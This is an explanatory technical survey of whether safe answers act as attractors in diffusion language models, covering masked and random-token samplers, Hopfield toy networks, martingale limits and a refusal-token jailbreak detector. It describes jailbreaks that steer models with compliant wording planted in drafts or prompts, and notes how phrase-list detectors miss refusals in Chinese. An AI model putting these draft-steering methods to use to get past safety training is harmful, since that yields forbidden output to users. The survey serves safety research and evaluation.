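# Safe behavior as an attractor in generators that refine their output step by step

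## Generators that revise their output, and what an attractor is

A language model is a program that produces text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models write from left to right. They compute a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, pick one, append it and repeat. Other generators work on the whole response at once. They start with a full-length response made of noise or blanks and improve it over a series of steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Diffusion language models are the main example. A left-to-right model can also work this way if a program repeatedly feeds its text back to it for correction. In both cases, the *draft* is the response as it stands at a given step, including any positions that still hold noise or a blank.

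The claim under test is that safe answers are attractors of such a process. This means that when something pushes a draft part of the way towards a harmful answer, the remaining steps tend to bring it back. If the claim is true, extra refinement steps repair mistakes, and a developer could make answers somewhat safer just by running more of them. Otherwise, those steps can spread a mistake through the whole answer, because each one fits the rest of the text to the bad fragment. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, propose that diffusion "progressively suppresses unsafe generations", and their formal model assumes that each step multiplies the probability of unsafe text by some factor below one. With a factor of 0.9, twenty steps would leave about 12% of the initial probability. However, nothing in the training of these models guarantees that the factor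 is below one. Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, found that compliant wording in a half-finished draft can steer even safety-trained models to a harmful ending.

### Masked diffusion

LLaDA and Dream, two models that recur in the safety experiments, use masks as their noise. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. They trained it on ordinary text by drawing a random masking rate between 0 and 1, replacing each token with a mask symbol with that probability, and having the network predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To generate text, the model reverses the masking by replacing mask symbols with predicted tokens.

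Suppose the response has eight positions and the sampler (the procedure that turns predictions into text) takes four steps. The first draft is eight masks. The network takes in the user's prompt and this draft, and predicts a token for each of the eight positions at once. The sampler keeps two of these predictions and masks the other six again. In the second step, the network uses the prompt and the two kept tokens to predict the six masked positions again, and the sampler keeps two more. The last two steps fill the remaining four positions in the same way.

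In general, time runs from 1 (all masks) to 0 (finished text), and a step from time t to time s remasks, on average, a fraction s/t of the new predictions. In the example, the fractions are three quarters, two thirds, a half and finally zero. In theory, the sampler should choose which predictions to remask at random. Nie and colleagues also tried remasking those to which the network gave the lowest probability, so that the sampler keeps the most probable ones.

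*Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scheme, but training started from the weights of a left-to-right model, Qwen2.5. A left-to-right model predicts the fifth token from the first four, whereas LLaDA or Dream may predict it from the second, ninth and twentieth, if those are the ones already filled in. Later parts of an answer can therefore influence earlier ones.

Masked diffusion, like left-to-right generation, cannot change a token after writing it. LLaDA's update rule keeps every written token with probability 1. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) calls such tokens "frozen". The distinction between *frozen tokens* and *revisable tokens*, which later steps may overwrite, matters throughout this subject. A draft in LLaDA can therefore recover from a bad word in only two ways. The sampler may discard the word instead of keeping it, so it never enters the next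 draft. Or the positions around the word may fill up in a way that reverses its sense, as when a refusal follows a compliant opening.

Freezing tokens causes the most trouble early in generation. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) explains that the first predictions rest on very little visible text and are often unreliable, yet any that the sampler keeps stay to the end. Early tokens also seem to matter for safety. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokens LLaDA and Dream commit early can strongly affect whether the final answer is safe.

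Freezing depends partly on the sampler, and developers can relax it. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to put masks back on some positions that already hold a word so that the network predicts them again with more context. Another, used by Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *LLaDA2.1*, is to let the model overwrite words directly. At each step, their model fills a mask when its best candidate passes a confidence threshold, and replaces a written token when a different candidate passes a separate threshold. Some masked models can therefore revise words they have already written, so anyone testing the attractor claim has to check which sampler was running.

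A generator that can revise its output doesn't necessarily fix its mistakes. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* notes that standard masked training scores only the masked positions, so the network's probabilities for words already in the draft are a poor guide to whether those words are right. Bie and colleagues addressed this by adding random wrong tokens to the training text and teaching the model to restore the originals. But in use, a model has to correct its own mistakes, which are fluent and confident, unlike random tokens. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, instead trained the smaller LLaDA2.1 model on its own errors. Accuracy generally rose, and the model made fewer edits. The difference between random errors and a model's own could also matter for safety, since a well-written harmful paragraph looks nothing like random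 tokens.

### Random-token diffusion

Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026). The model has no masks, and its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4, a left-to-right model. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives the full sampling procedure.

The model writes in blocks of 256 positions called canvases. Each canvas starts as random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000, so the first draft is gibberish. At each step, the network reads the whole canvas and computes a probability distribution over possible tokens for every position. The sampler draws one token per position from these distributions, then ranks the positions by entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and hence how uncertain the prediction is. Starting with the most certain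 position, it keeps drawn tokens until their total entropy reaches a small limit, and it fills every other position with a new random token. The network also receives a summary of its previous predictions, so it retains some information about the positions that were randomized. Sampling stops when the average entropy is very low and the most likely tokens have not changed since the previous step. It takes about 12 steps on average and at most 48.

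At each step, the network predicts all 256 positions in the current canvas again, so a token the sampler kept earlier can still change to another word or to noise. Once a canvas is finished, its tokens no longer change, and it becomes context for the next one. DiffusionGemma therefore writes a long answer as a series of blocks and can revise only the block it is working on.

The technical report shows the effect with an arithmetic problem, 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², and an instruction to give the answer before the working. Left-to-right Gemma 4 opens with −1, works through the problem, arrives at −25 and appends a correction. DiffusionGemma also starts with −1 in the answer position, but as the working appears further along the canvas, it changes the answer to −15 and then to the correct −25. The whole process takes five steps. Engels, McDougall and colleagues saw the same thing in *How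 transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* when they asked for a count of perfect squares followed by the list. The model guessed wrong, listed the squares, and then changed the count.

These are single examples that the developers and their colleagues picked to show the mechanism, and in each one the rest of the canvas provides evidence against the first guess. A harmful answer may be coherent throughout and so provide no such evidence. Revision can also fail when there are many contradictions. On Sudoku puzzles, the released model could overwrite its guesses but solved none, using about 41 steps on average. After fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 84% in about 11 steps.

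### Self-revision loops

An ordinary left-to-right model can revise its own output in a loop. The model writes an answer, a program puts that answer in a new prompt with an instruction to check or improve it, and the model writes another version. The program repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the text stops changing. Each round is one step, in which the model rewrites the whole text, and the draft is the full text at the end of the round.

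As in any left-to-right generation, the model cannot change a token once it has written it, but in the next round it can revise anything, including the length and the order of the argument. It can also copy the old draft word for word, and a text that it returns unchanged is a fixed point of the loop, whether or not the text is good. Because the prompt contains the full old draft while the model writes the new one, mistakes in the old draft can influence the rewrite.

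A loop can remove a mistake from the text. Bie and colleagues also credit self-correction to left-to-right models that reason at length before answering, but those models add the correction after the mistake and both remain in the text, as with Gemma 4's −1.

### Energy, attractors, basins and barriers

An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. Its *basin* is the set of starting states that lead to it. For safe text, the attractor would have to be a set, because there are many ways to word a refusal and many harmless answers. Some systems also have an *energy*, a number attached to each state that the dynamics tend to lower. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, compare such a system to a ball rolling downhill. The attractors are the valley floors, and the *barrier* between two valleys is the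 climb needed to get from one to the other. A diffusion language model may or may not have an energy, but the terms can be defined exactly in a small system that does.

The physicist John Hopfield described that kind of system in 1982, as a model of memory. Take four units, each of which is either + or −, and store the pattern (+,+,−,−). To do so, give every pair of units a weight equal to the product of their two entries in the pattern. Units 1 and 2 have the same sign, so their weight is +1, as is the weight between units 3 and 4. The other four pairs have opposite signs and get −1. No unit connects to itself. The energy of any state s is

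E = −(w₁₂s₁s₂ + w₁₃s₁s₃ + w₁₄s₁s₄ + w₂₃s₂s₃ + w₂₄s₂s₄ + w₃₄s₃s₄).

At the stored pattern, all six terms equal +1 and the energy is −6. Flipping the first unit gives (−,+,−,−). The three terms that contain unit 1 become −1, the other three stay at +1, and the energy rises to 0.

An update sets a unit to the sign of the sum of the other units' values, each multiplied by its connecting weight. For the flipped unit the sum is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, so the unit turns back to + and the energy drops back to −6. The other three units would keep their values if updated first, so the network corrects one wrong unit whatever the order of updates.

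The network has only sixteen states, and they fall into five groups:

| Units that differ from (+,+,−,−) | Number of states | Energy | Where updating leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | stays put |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | (+,+,−,−) |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | either pattern, depending on which unit updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | (−,−,+,+) |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | stays put |

Getting from the stored pattern to its opposite means climbing from −6 to +2, so the barrier is 8. The six states at the top belong to neither basin for certain. If chance picks the first unit to update, they go each way half of the time. (Krotov and colleagues use a formula in which units also connect to themselves. It lowers all of these energies by 2 and leaves the barrier the same.)

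The pattern in the last row, (−,−,+,+), is also an attractor, although nobody chose to store it. Reversing both signs in a product leaves the product unchanged, so the inverted pattern gives exactly the same weights as the original. It is just as stable, and its basin is just as large. Anyone who tested the network only by flipping one unit of the intended pattern would see perfect recovery and never discover the other attractor.

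An earlier version of DiffusionGemma offers a loose parallel. According to the technical report, when limited to 48 steps, the model would begin a sensible chain of reasoning and then collapse into repeating the same tokens. Entropy fell so low in these loops that they met the stopping rule's criterion for finished text. The model had evidently acquired a stable ending that its developers did not want, though no one had measured a basin of attraction. Further training removed most of the loops.

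The same network also shows what freezing does. If unit 1 is frozen at the wrong value while the other three are correct, the error persists but does not spread, because each of the others still gets a sum with the right sign. If the others are blank instead, and a blank counts as zero, unit 2's sum depends only on unit 1. Unit 2 becomes −, units 3 and 4 become +, and the network ends up in the inverted pattern. A real masked model is far less simple and also draws on the prompt, but the toy case shows how one token frozen early could do more damage than the same token written late.

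### Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success

*Refusal training* is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides such an answer into a short, often formulaic statement of refusal and a rationale that explains it. Yamabe and Sakuma point out that for masked diffusion models, this training normally starts from a fully masked draft. The model learns to refuse from that starting point but gets no practice in recovering from a draft that already contains harmful text. In Hopfield network terms, the training may create an attractor without making its basin wide.

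A *jailbreak* is an attempt to make a model produce output that its developer's rules forbid. *Adversarial context* is text chosen for this purpose, and it can act through the prompt, the starting draft or a draft in progress. Harmful text in a revisable draft displaces the state, like a flipped unit, and the dynamics may undo it. Text in the prompt stays there at every step and alters the rule for updating the draft, which is closer to changing the weights. A model might recover reliably from a disturbed draft and still go wrong under a hostile prompt, so a test of the first kind does not show how the model handles the second.

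The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that end in an answer judged harmful. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. A phrase list can wrongly count a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack. Because the rate depends only on the final answer, a model whose drafts never turn harmful can score the same as one whose drafts turn harmful and then recover, although only the recovery would be evidence of an attractor.

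## Describing the generator as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns each state into the next. Testing whether safe answers are attractors in a text generator requires first deciding what the state and the rule are, what stays fixed, and which final states count as safe. These choices can change the result.

### The state, the update rule and the prompt

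The current draft is the natural choice of state for a masked model. LLaDA's network receives only the prompt and the draft, so two runs on the same prompt that reach the same draft at the same step have the same probabilities for everything after it, however they got there. A state needs this property, and in DiffusionGemma the draft alone lacks it because the network also receives a summary of its previous predictions. A tester who replaces words in the draft but leaves the summary unchanged has disturbed only part of the state. The summary may then bring the old words back, which would look like the pull of an attractor.

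Token probabilities or hidden activations (the numbers inside the network) could also be used to describe the system's state. In a masked model, the prompt and the draft determine both, so they add no information about where the run is heading. But they are useful for measurement because they vary smoothly, whereas a token either changes or doesn't. They are less suitable for testing how the system responds to a disturbance, because the network recomputes its activations at every step and a change to them lasts only if it alters a token.

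The update rule consists of the network and the sampler, including how the sampler chooses which positions to mask again, the number of steps, and the temperature, which sets how much randomness enters the choice of tokens. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, generated responses of 128 tokens at temperature zero, with a sampler that kept the most confident prediction at each step. These settings make generation deterministic, so each draft leads to exactly one final response. At a higher temperature, the same draft could lead to a safe response in one run and a harmful one in another. The number of steps matters because with fewer steps the sampler has to fill in several tokens at once, choosing each before the others are set.

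The prompt stays fixed during a run and acts on every step, so each prompt defines a different system with its own basins. An average over prompts can hide these differences. A 90% recovery rate over 100 prompts could mean that nine out of ten runs recover on every prompt, or that all runs recover on 90 prompts and none recover on the other ten.

### The safe set

Bach and colleagues divide all possible responses into a safe set and a harmful set, and they include harmless answers in the safe set as well as refusals. A tester who counts only refusals can reach the opposite conclusion from one who counts both. Suppose that model B is a version of model A with extra training in offering harmless alternatives, and that a tester disturbs 100 drafts from each:

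| | Refusals | Harmless answers | Harmful answers | Safe, counting refusals only | Safe, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 90% |

Model B gives half as many harmful answers, but it looks much less stable when only refusals count as safe. Counting only refusals also puts the edge of the basin in the wrong place, because a draft that changes from a refusal to harmless advice is counted as an escape.

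A judge that looks only for a refusal phrase makes the opposite error and accepts an answer that opens with an apology and then complies. Sorting outputs into only safe and unsafe also leaves no place for gibberish, which is harmless in a sense, so the tester may record a recovery when the disturbance has broken the model. It seems best to count incoherent final outputs separately.

### Where the textbook definition fails

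*On topological properties of compact attractors on Hausdorff spaces* (2023) gives the standard definition of an attractor, which is a bounded, closed set of states that meets three conditions. A system that starts in the set stays in it (invariance), one that starts close enough stays close (stability), and one that starts nearby gets ever closer over time (attraction).

The definition sets no limit on "as time goes on", but a generator stops. Krotov and colleagues point out that once an energy-based memory has settled, the exact moment of reading out the answer doesn't matter. The timing does matter for DiffusionGemma, which takes at most 48 steps per canvas, so a draft that would have recovered at step 60 counts as a failure.

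The rule also changes during generation, because the sampler masks a different fraction of its predictions at each step, and some networks take the noise level as an input. For systems with changing rules, *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) describes the pullback attractor, a family of sets, one for each moment, that the system approaches as its starting time moves further into the past. This definition doesn't apply to a generator either, because a generator has a definite first step. The idea of a separate set for each moment is still useful, since a draft that is safe at step 5 may be dangerous at step 50.

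Random sampling adds another difficulty, because a draft very close to a refusal can still have some chance of ending up harmful. Any definition therefore has to use probabilities.

Frozen tokens make the invariance condition trivial. Once LLaDA has filled its last mask, nothing changes, so every finished text is invariant, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer. Every finished text is also stable, because changing one word leaves the result exactly one word away. But the changed word never changes back, so no finished text attracts another. An unchanging finished answer is therefore no evidence of an attractor, and any attraction in such a model has to happen while there are still masks to fill.

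### A definition for a fixed number of steps

*Optimizing the stable behavior of parameter-dependent dynamical systems* (2011) is a better starting point. It begins with a target region, defines the region's basin as the states that end up there, and records how long each state takes to arrive. For a generator, the definition must also include a deadline and the probability of reaching the region by then.

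For a fixed prompt, sampler and number of steps, the *safe-ending probability* h(x, k) of a draft x at step k is the probability that the sampler, continued from x, ends in the safe set. The basin at step k is the set of drafts for which h(x, k) is at least a chosen level, such as 80%.

To test whether this basin is wide, the tester takes drafts from runs that were heading for a safe ending, changes d tokens in each at step k, and lets the sampler finish. The *return rate* is the share that still end in the safe set. If the return rate is at least 80%, the safe set acts as an attractor at step k against disturbances of that kind and size. Any such claim has to name the kind of disturbance, such as random tokens or fluent harmful text.

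The step at which the tester replaces tokens matters just as much. In the earlier example of eight positions and four steps, if the tester replaces both tokens after the first step, the model still has six masks to fill and can use them to reverse the meaning of the replacements. After the third step, only two masks remain. After the fourth, none remain, and the return rate is just the share of altered texts that the judge still accepts as safe. A single return rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the step at which the tokens were replaced.

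Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, used a similar procedure to measure basins in image models. He made 20 noisy copies of an image, removed the noise in ten steps with a deterministic sampler, and counted the copies that came back close to the original. He then raised the noise until fewer than 80% did. The distance between the image and its recoverable noisy version gave the radius of the basin, and he took the volume of a ball with that radius as the basin's volume. This assumes the basin extends equally far in all directions. A safe basin could be wide in most directions but very narrow towards one harmful answer, and random noise would almost never point in that direction.

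### Diffusion models as associative memories

The best evidence that diffusion models have basins at all comes from work that treats them as memories of their training data. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, start with an idealized image model that has learned its training images ξ₁ to ξ_K perfectly. Up to terms that don't depend on the image, its energy is

E(x, t) = −2σ²t log Σ_μ exp(−‖x − ξ_μ‖² / 2σ²t),

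where x is the noisy image, σ²t is the variance of the noise at time t, and the sum runs over the training images. Modern versions of the Hopfield network have an energy of the same form, with stored patterns in place of training images.

With one training image, the energy has a single valley at that image. With two training "images", the numbers −1 and +1, the number of valleys depends on the noise variance. Below 1, there are two valleys, which move towards −1 and +1 as the noise falls. Above 1, there is a single valley at 0, which was never in the training data. A valley like this is a *spurious state*, as was the inverted pattern in the four-unit network. The energy landscape changes as the noise falls, which is why Krotov and colleagues describe a diffusion model as an "intrinsically non-equilibrium system".

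Pham, Raya and colleagues then looked for these states in trained networks. They used four image collections (handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and churches) and trained models on 38 different amounts of data from each, starting with just two images. From every model they drew four times as many samples as it had training images, and sorted them into three groups:

- A *memorized* sample is a near-copy of a training image.
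- A *spurious* sample isn't in the training data, but the model produces it more than once.
- A *generalized* sample has no near-copy in either set.

Models trained on little data mostly produced memorized samples, and those trained on a lot of data mostly produced generalized ones. Spurious samples were most common at intermediate amounts of data. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model generated repeatedly although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. Memorized samples had the largest basins and spurious samples the next largest, while the basins of generalized samples had almost no volume.

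Spurious samples were never common, though their measured share depends on the number of samples. In one case, Pham reports that it rose from 4% to about 6% when that number doubled. Still, the results fit the idea that a safe attractor, if one exists, must be a broad set of answers, because in a model with plenty of training data, a single answer would have almost no basin of its own. Stock refusal phrases may be an exception. Fine-tuning repeats them many times, so they may behave more like memorized images, but these experiments did not test that.

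Text models behave similarly. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) trained small random-token diffusion models on different amounts of text. They replaced some of the tokens in a sentence with random ones, ran the sampler, and counted how many of the original tokens came back. With little training data, the models restored training sentences perfectly and rewrote unseen ones. As the data grew, recovery fell for training sentences and rose for unseen ones until the two rates met. Larger models needed more data to reach that point.

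These basins do not depend on an energy. Training rewards a model for giving each correct token a high probability given the other tokens, which makes the correct token much more probable than the alternatives. This lead can survive some errors elsewhere in the sentence. The four-unit network shows why. When all the other units are right, the sum for each unit has size 3 and the correct sign. One wrong neighbour reduces the size to 1, which still gives the right answer, and two wrong neighbours reverse the sign. A larger lead would tolerate more errors. The argument also works if unit 1 influences unit 2 more strongly than unit 2 influences unit 1, even though the Hopfield energy formula no longer applies.

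In their text study, Pham and colleagues caution that a high recovery rate for unseen sentences does not prove that a basin has formed, since a model that predicts missing words well would also score highly. They still use the word "basin", partly because the sampler returns close to the original sentence and partly because the words it gets "wrong" are usually valid alternatives. Similarly, a model that completes a damaged refusal may be returning to a safe attractor or may just be good at finishing sentences.

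### Whether a trained model follows an energy

The energy formula for images assumes perfect learning. A real image model outputs a direction in which to change each noisy image, and the usual design doesn't force these directions to be the downhill slopes of any landscape. One can test whether they are by adding up the climbs and descents around a closed loop, which would cancel on a real landscape.

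*Are We Really Learning the Score Function?* (2025) reports that trained diffusion networks fail checks of this kind. The failure can be slight. In networks trained on a physics problem, *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) found a part that could not come from an energy, but it was orders of magnitude smaller than in a random field. An energy may therefore be a reasonable approximation for some models. But *Give Me a Brake!* (2026) points out that when a network follows one rule at every noise level, even the ideal rule need not come from an energy.

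*On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) proves that following an energy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to sample exactly from the right distribution, so good output doesn't show that a model follows one.

Text has no gradient because tokens are discrete. In a masked model with frozen tokens, however, the number of masks falls at every step, which meets the basic requirement for an energy. This energy is useless for safety because every finished text has zero masks, so refusals and harmful answers have the same energy. The attractor claim needs an energy that distinguishes between them.

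### What the kinetic energy result shows

Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Diffusion Models as Energy Minimization*, proved that masked diffusion minimizes an energy if it reveals its tokens at the right pace. This may sound like the missing landscape, but the energy in question is kinetic. In mechanics, kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and here the "speed" is the rate at which drafts turn into other drafts. With time running from 0 (all masks) to 1 (finished text), the reverse of LLaDA's convention, the formula is

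E_k = 𝔼 Σ_{x≠z} Q_t(z, x)² / (γ̇_t p_t(x)).

Here z is the current draft and x is another draft it could become. Q_t(z, x) is the rate of change from z to x at time t, and p_t(x) is the probability that the process is at x. The weighting γ_t rises from 0 to 1, and the penalty on change is smaller when its slope γ̇_t is steeper. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over all times and over the drafts z that occur at each time.

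For a response of a single token, the formula reduces to

E = ∫₀¹ α̇_t² / (γ̇_t α_t(1 − α_t)) dt,

where α_t is the probability that the sampler has revealed the token by time t, and α̇_t is its slope. The minimum is at α_t = sin²(πγ_t/2). There is a simple geometric reason. Take the square roots of α_t and 1 − α_t as the coordinates of a point. Their squares add up to 1, so the point travels along a quarter of a circle, and the cheapest way to do this is at constant speed as measured by γ_t.

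With the plain weighting γ_t = t, the minimum of the objective is π², or about 9.9. A schedule that reveals tokens at a constant rate, α_t = t, makes the objective infinite, because the denominator shrinks to zero at both ends. With the weighting γ_t = (2/π) arcsin √t, however, the constant rate is optimal and also gives π². Each schedule is optimal for some weighting. The theorem concerns how much of the text to reveal early and how much late, and Chen and colleagues used it to tune this pacing. On LLaDA, their tuned schedules matched the constant rate with half as many steps on two coding benchmarks and a quarter as many on a mathematics benchmark, but brought no improvement on two other benchmarks.

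Bach and colleagues go well beyond this result, arguing that safety training reshapes the energy into a safe basin and a harmful basin with a barrier between them. The theorem does not support this claim. Basins require a potential, which assigns a height to each individual draft, whereas kinetic energy assigns a single value to the whole process from first step to last. That value can be at its minimum even where there are no basins. On a flat plain, for example, moving in a straight line at constant speed minimizes the kinetic energy of getting from one point to another in a given time.

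The proof by Chen and colleagues gives a more specific reason. In a draft with m masks, the probabilities of all possible tokens at each mask add up to 1, so the sum over next drafts depends only on m and the schedule, not on how the model divides probability among tokens. The kinetic energy is therefore a term that depends only on the schedule, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the length of the response and the size of the vocabulary. Two models with the same response length, vocabulary size and schedule have the same kinetic energy, even if one always refuses harmful requests and the other always complies.

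Bach and colleagues prove that crossing from safe to harmful takes a minimum amount of kinetic energy. They define the *safety energy gap* as the log-odds of a safe against a harmful ending, and estimate it from refusal and compliance tokens. Moving the estimate from +δ to −δ takes kinetic energy at least proportional to δ² divided by the time taken, so the minimum halves if the crossing takes twice as long. The height of an energy barrier, by contrast, would not depend on the speed of crossing. The bound limits how little energy a model needs to change its predictions in a given time, and it would apply equally to a harmful draft returning to safety. Their measurements of refusal and compliance tokens may still be informative, but experiments have yet to show that basins exist.

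### One distribution, different dynamics

A model's final answers aren't enough to identify its basins, because systems that move in very different ways can produce the same distribution of states. So a model that nearly always refuses isn't necessarily drawn towards refusal.

A settled random process is in *detailed balance* if it goes from any state A to any state B as often as from B to A. Breaking this balance adds a circulation, like a current going round a lake without changing the water level. Lu and Tang (2026), in *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, study this in the process that adds noise to the data. In their model, the noisy point x moves according to

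dx = −(I + Q)Ux dt + √2 dW,

where dW is random noise and I is the identity matrix. The symmetric matrix U determines the bell-shaped distribution in which the process settles. The antisymmetric matrix Q (whose entries change sign across the diagonal) makes it circulate and has no effect on that distribution.

A two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let U pull the point back at rate 1 in the first direction and rate 9 in the second. Without circulation, a push in the first direction dies away at rate 1. If Q has 2 and −2 off the diagonal, disturbances in both directions eventually die away at rate 5, and the final distribution is exactly the same. But circulation can also make a disturbance grow at first. A push of size 1 in the second direction, which would shrink from the start without circulation, turns towards the first direction and grows to about 1.2 before it fades.

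Lu and Tang found that circulation can also shift when generation commits to one class of output without changing when it locks onto a particular training example. Their experiments used simple mixtures of bell curves, so the size of the effect in a language model is unknown. But the general point also applies to text, since Chen and colleagues note that different transition rates can produce the same probabilities at every moment. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) similarly observes that, under certain conditions, an image model's full rule and the part of it derived from an energy function give the same distribution at each noise level.

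Two models can both refuse a harmful request 99% of the time, giving them the same 1% attack success rate, but produce their refusals differently. One writes its refusal in the first few steps and freezes it, while the other keeps revising the whole answer until the end. If a tester overwrites half of a nearly finished draft with compliant text, the first model can't remove that text, but the second may. Ordinary outputs don't show this difference, so the tester has to disturb the drafts to find it.

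## Measuring how far a draft leans towards a safe answer

Each run of a disturbance test shows only whether the final answer is safe. To find out how close a draft was to the edge of the basin, a tester has to measure the draft itself. The safe-ending probability h(x, k) is by definition that measurement, but estimating it takes a lot of compute, so researchers have used signals that take less. These signals are useful only to the extent that they track h.

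### Finishing the same draft many times

To estimate h, the tester saves a draft, lets the sampler finish it many times with fresh randomness, and calculates the fraction of completions that are safe. If 90 of 100 completions are safe, the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Rare harm takes many more completions to detect. If each completion has a 1% chance of being harmful, a batch of 100 will contain no harmful completions 37% of the time.

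Measuring every step of a 128-step run, with 100 completions per step, takes about as much computation as writing 6,400 full answers.

The method also needs a sampler with some randomness. Under deterministic decoding, h is 0 or 1 at every step, including the first, when the draft is all masks. A tester who wants values in between has to raise the temperature, which changes the system being tested. Otherwise, "leaning towards safety" needs another definition, such as how many tokens the tester can change before the final answer switches between safe and unsafe.

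### Why the average cannot rise

The sampler turns a draft x at step k into some next draft y with probability P_k(x, y). The chance of a safe ending from x is therefore the average of the chances from the possible next drafts:

h(x, k) = Σ_y P_k(x, y) h(y, k + 1).

Suppose x leads with equal probability to a draft with a 98% chance of ending safely and to one with an 82% chance. Then h is 90% at x. One step later, h is either 98% or 82% in each run, but it still averages 90% across runs. The same holds at every step, so the average of h over all of a model's own runs on a prompt never changes. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. The spread of h does change, because all runs start at the same value and each one finishes at 0% or 100%.

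This is true for any model, safe or unsafe, and any prompt, hostile or ordinary, as long as the prompt doesn't change during the run. It is also true for any other property of the final text, such as whether it contains the word "sorry".

The martingale property also limits how often a usually safe model can come close to harm and then recover. Suppose 2% of runs end in harm, and let f be the share of runs that, at some step, have at least a 50% chance of ending in harm. At least half of those runs do end in harm, so f/2 can't exceed 2%, and f is at most 4%. Since f includes the 2% of runs that end in harm, at most 2% of runs reach a 50% chance of harm and then end safely.

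A draft that looks compliant early on but ends in a refusal is weak evidence for an attractor, because half of all drafts with even odds of ending safely will do so by definition. He and colleagues describe runs of LLaDA-1.5 under attack in which a compliant word such as "Sure" appeared early and the final answer was a refusal. LLaDA-1.5 normally can't overwrite a token, so the early word was presumably a prediction that the sampler discarded, and these runs may never have been likely to end in a harmful answer. To find out, one would have to complete each early draft many times and count the harmful answers.

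None of this rules out an attractor. A disturbance comes from outside the model's process, so it can change h immediately. The average of h just after the disturbance is the expected return rate, and the average is flat again from there. Extra refinement steps may still make answers safer, because changing the number of steps changes the sampler, which can change h's starting value. Testing this requires comparing samplers with different numbers of steps, rather than following one sampler from its first step to its last.

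### The safety energy gap

Bach and colleagues' safety energy gap is the log-odds of a safe ending against a harmful one, which expresses h on a different scale. A 98% chance of safety gives a gap of log 49, or 3.9, and even odds give zero. Unlike h, the gap can rise or fall on average as the draft is refined. In the example above, the draft at 90% has a gap of 2.2, while the two possible next drafts have gaps of 3.9 and 1.5, which average 2.7. The average gap has risen although the average chance of a safe ending has not, so a curve of rising gaps in mostly safe runs is not a sign of attraction.

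Bach and colleagues could not compute this gap directly, and with their deterministic sampler it would be plus or minus infinity from the first step. They instead used the network's predictions for the masked positions. At each masked position, they added up the probabilities of 36 refusal tokens (such as "sorry" and "cannot") and, separately, of 32 compliance tokens (such as "sure" and "here"). The gap at that position is the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals, and the gap for the draft is the sum over all masked positions.

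For example, a refusal mass of 0.30 and a compliance mass of 0.03 give a gap of log 10, or 2.3. A draft with eight masks like this has a total gap of 18.4. After the sampler fills four of them, the total is 9.2, even if the predictions for the other four haven't changed. The average per masked position is therefore better for comparing drafts of different lengths.

Estimating the probability of a safe ending from these word counts requires three assumptions. The first is that the masked positions are independent. The second is that a text made entirely of safe tokens is safe, although harmful instructions can consist of ordinary words. The third is that the two lists cover most of the probability of safe and harmful text. If the refusal list captures only a tenth of the safe probability, this alone could cause an error of log 10 per position, as large as the whole gap in the example. A list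 of 36 refusal tokens could easily miss that much, because Bach and colleagues also count harmless answers as safe.

Their own results suggest that a gap of zero is not the boundary between refusing and complying. With 64-token responses, the average gap per position for harmless requests was 1.10 on LLaDA and 2.41 on Dream. Refusal tokens were therefore typically about 3 times as probable as compliance tokens on LLaDA and about 11 times as probable on Dream, even though a model should answer these requests.

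A test in Chinese shows that the detector depends heavily on its lists. LLaDA refused 73% of a set of harmful Chinese requests, but it refused in Chinese, so the English lists picked up very little of this. The full detector caught 78% of plain harmful requests in English but only 6% in Chinese. When Bach and colleagues derived new lists from the model's Chinese output, the refusal signal separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than it had in English.

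### Reading the gap before and during generation

Bach and colleagues built their detector from three signals:

- The *step-0 ratio* is the total refusal mass divided by the total compliance mass while the response is still all masks.
- The *refusal slope* is the rate at which the summed gap changes over the first quarter of the steps.
- The *full-vocabulary slope* measures how quickly the network's scores for all tokens move away from their initial values over the first half of the steps.

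They tested these on 920 harmful requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on 450 harmless ones, 250 of them chosen to sound dangerous. They used the harmful requests both in plain form and under attacks that altered the starting draft or replaced predictions during generation. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

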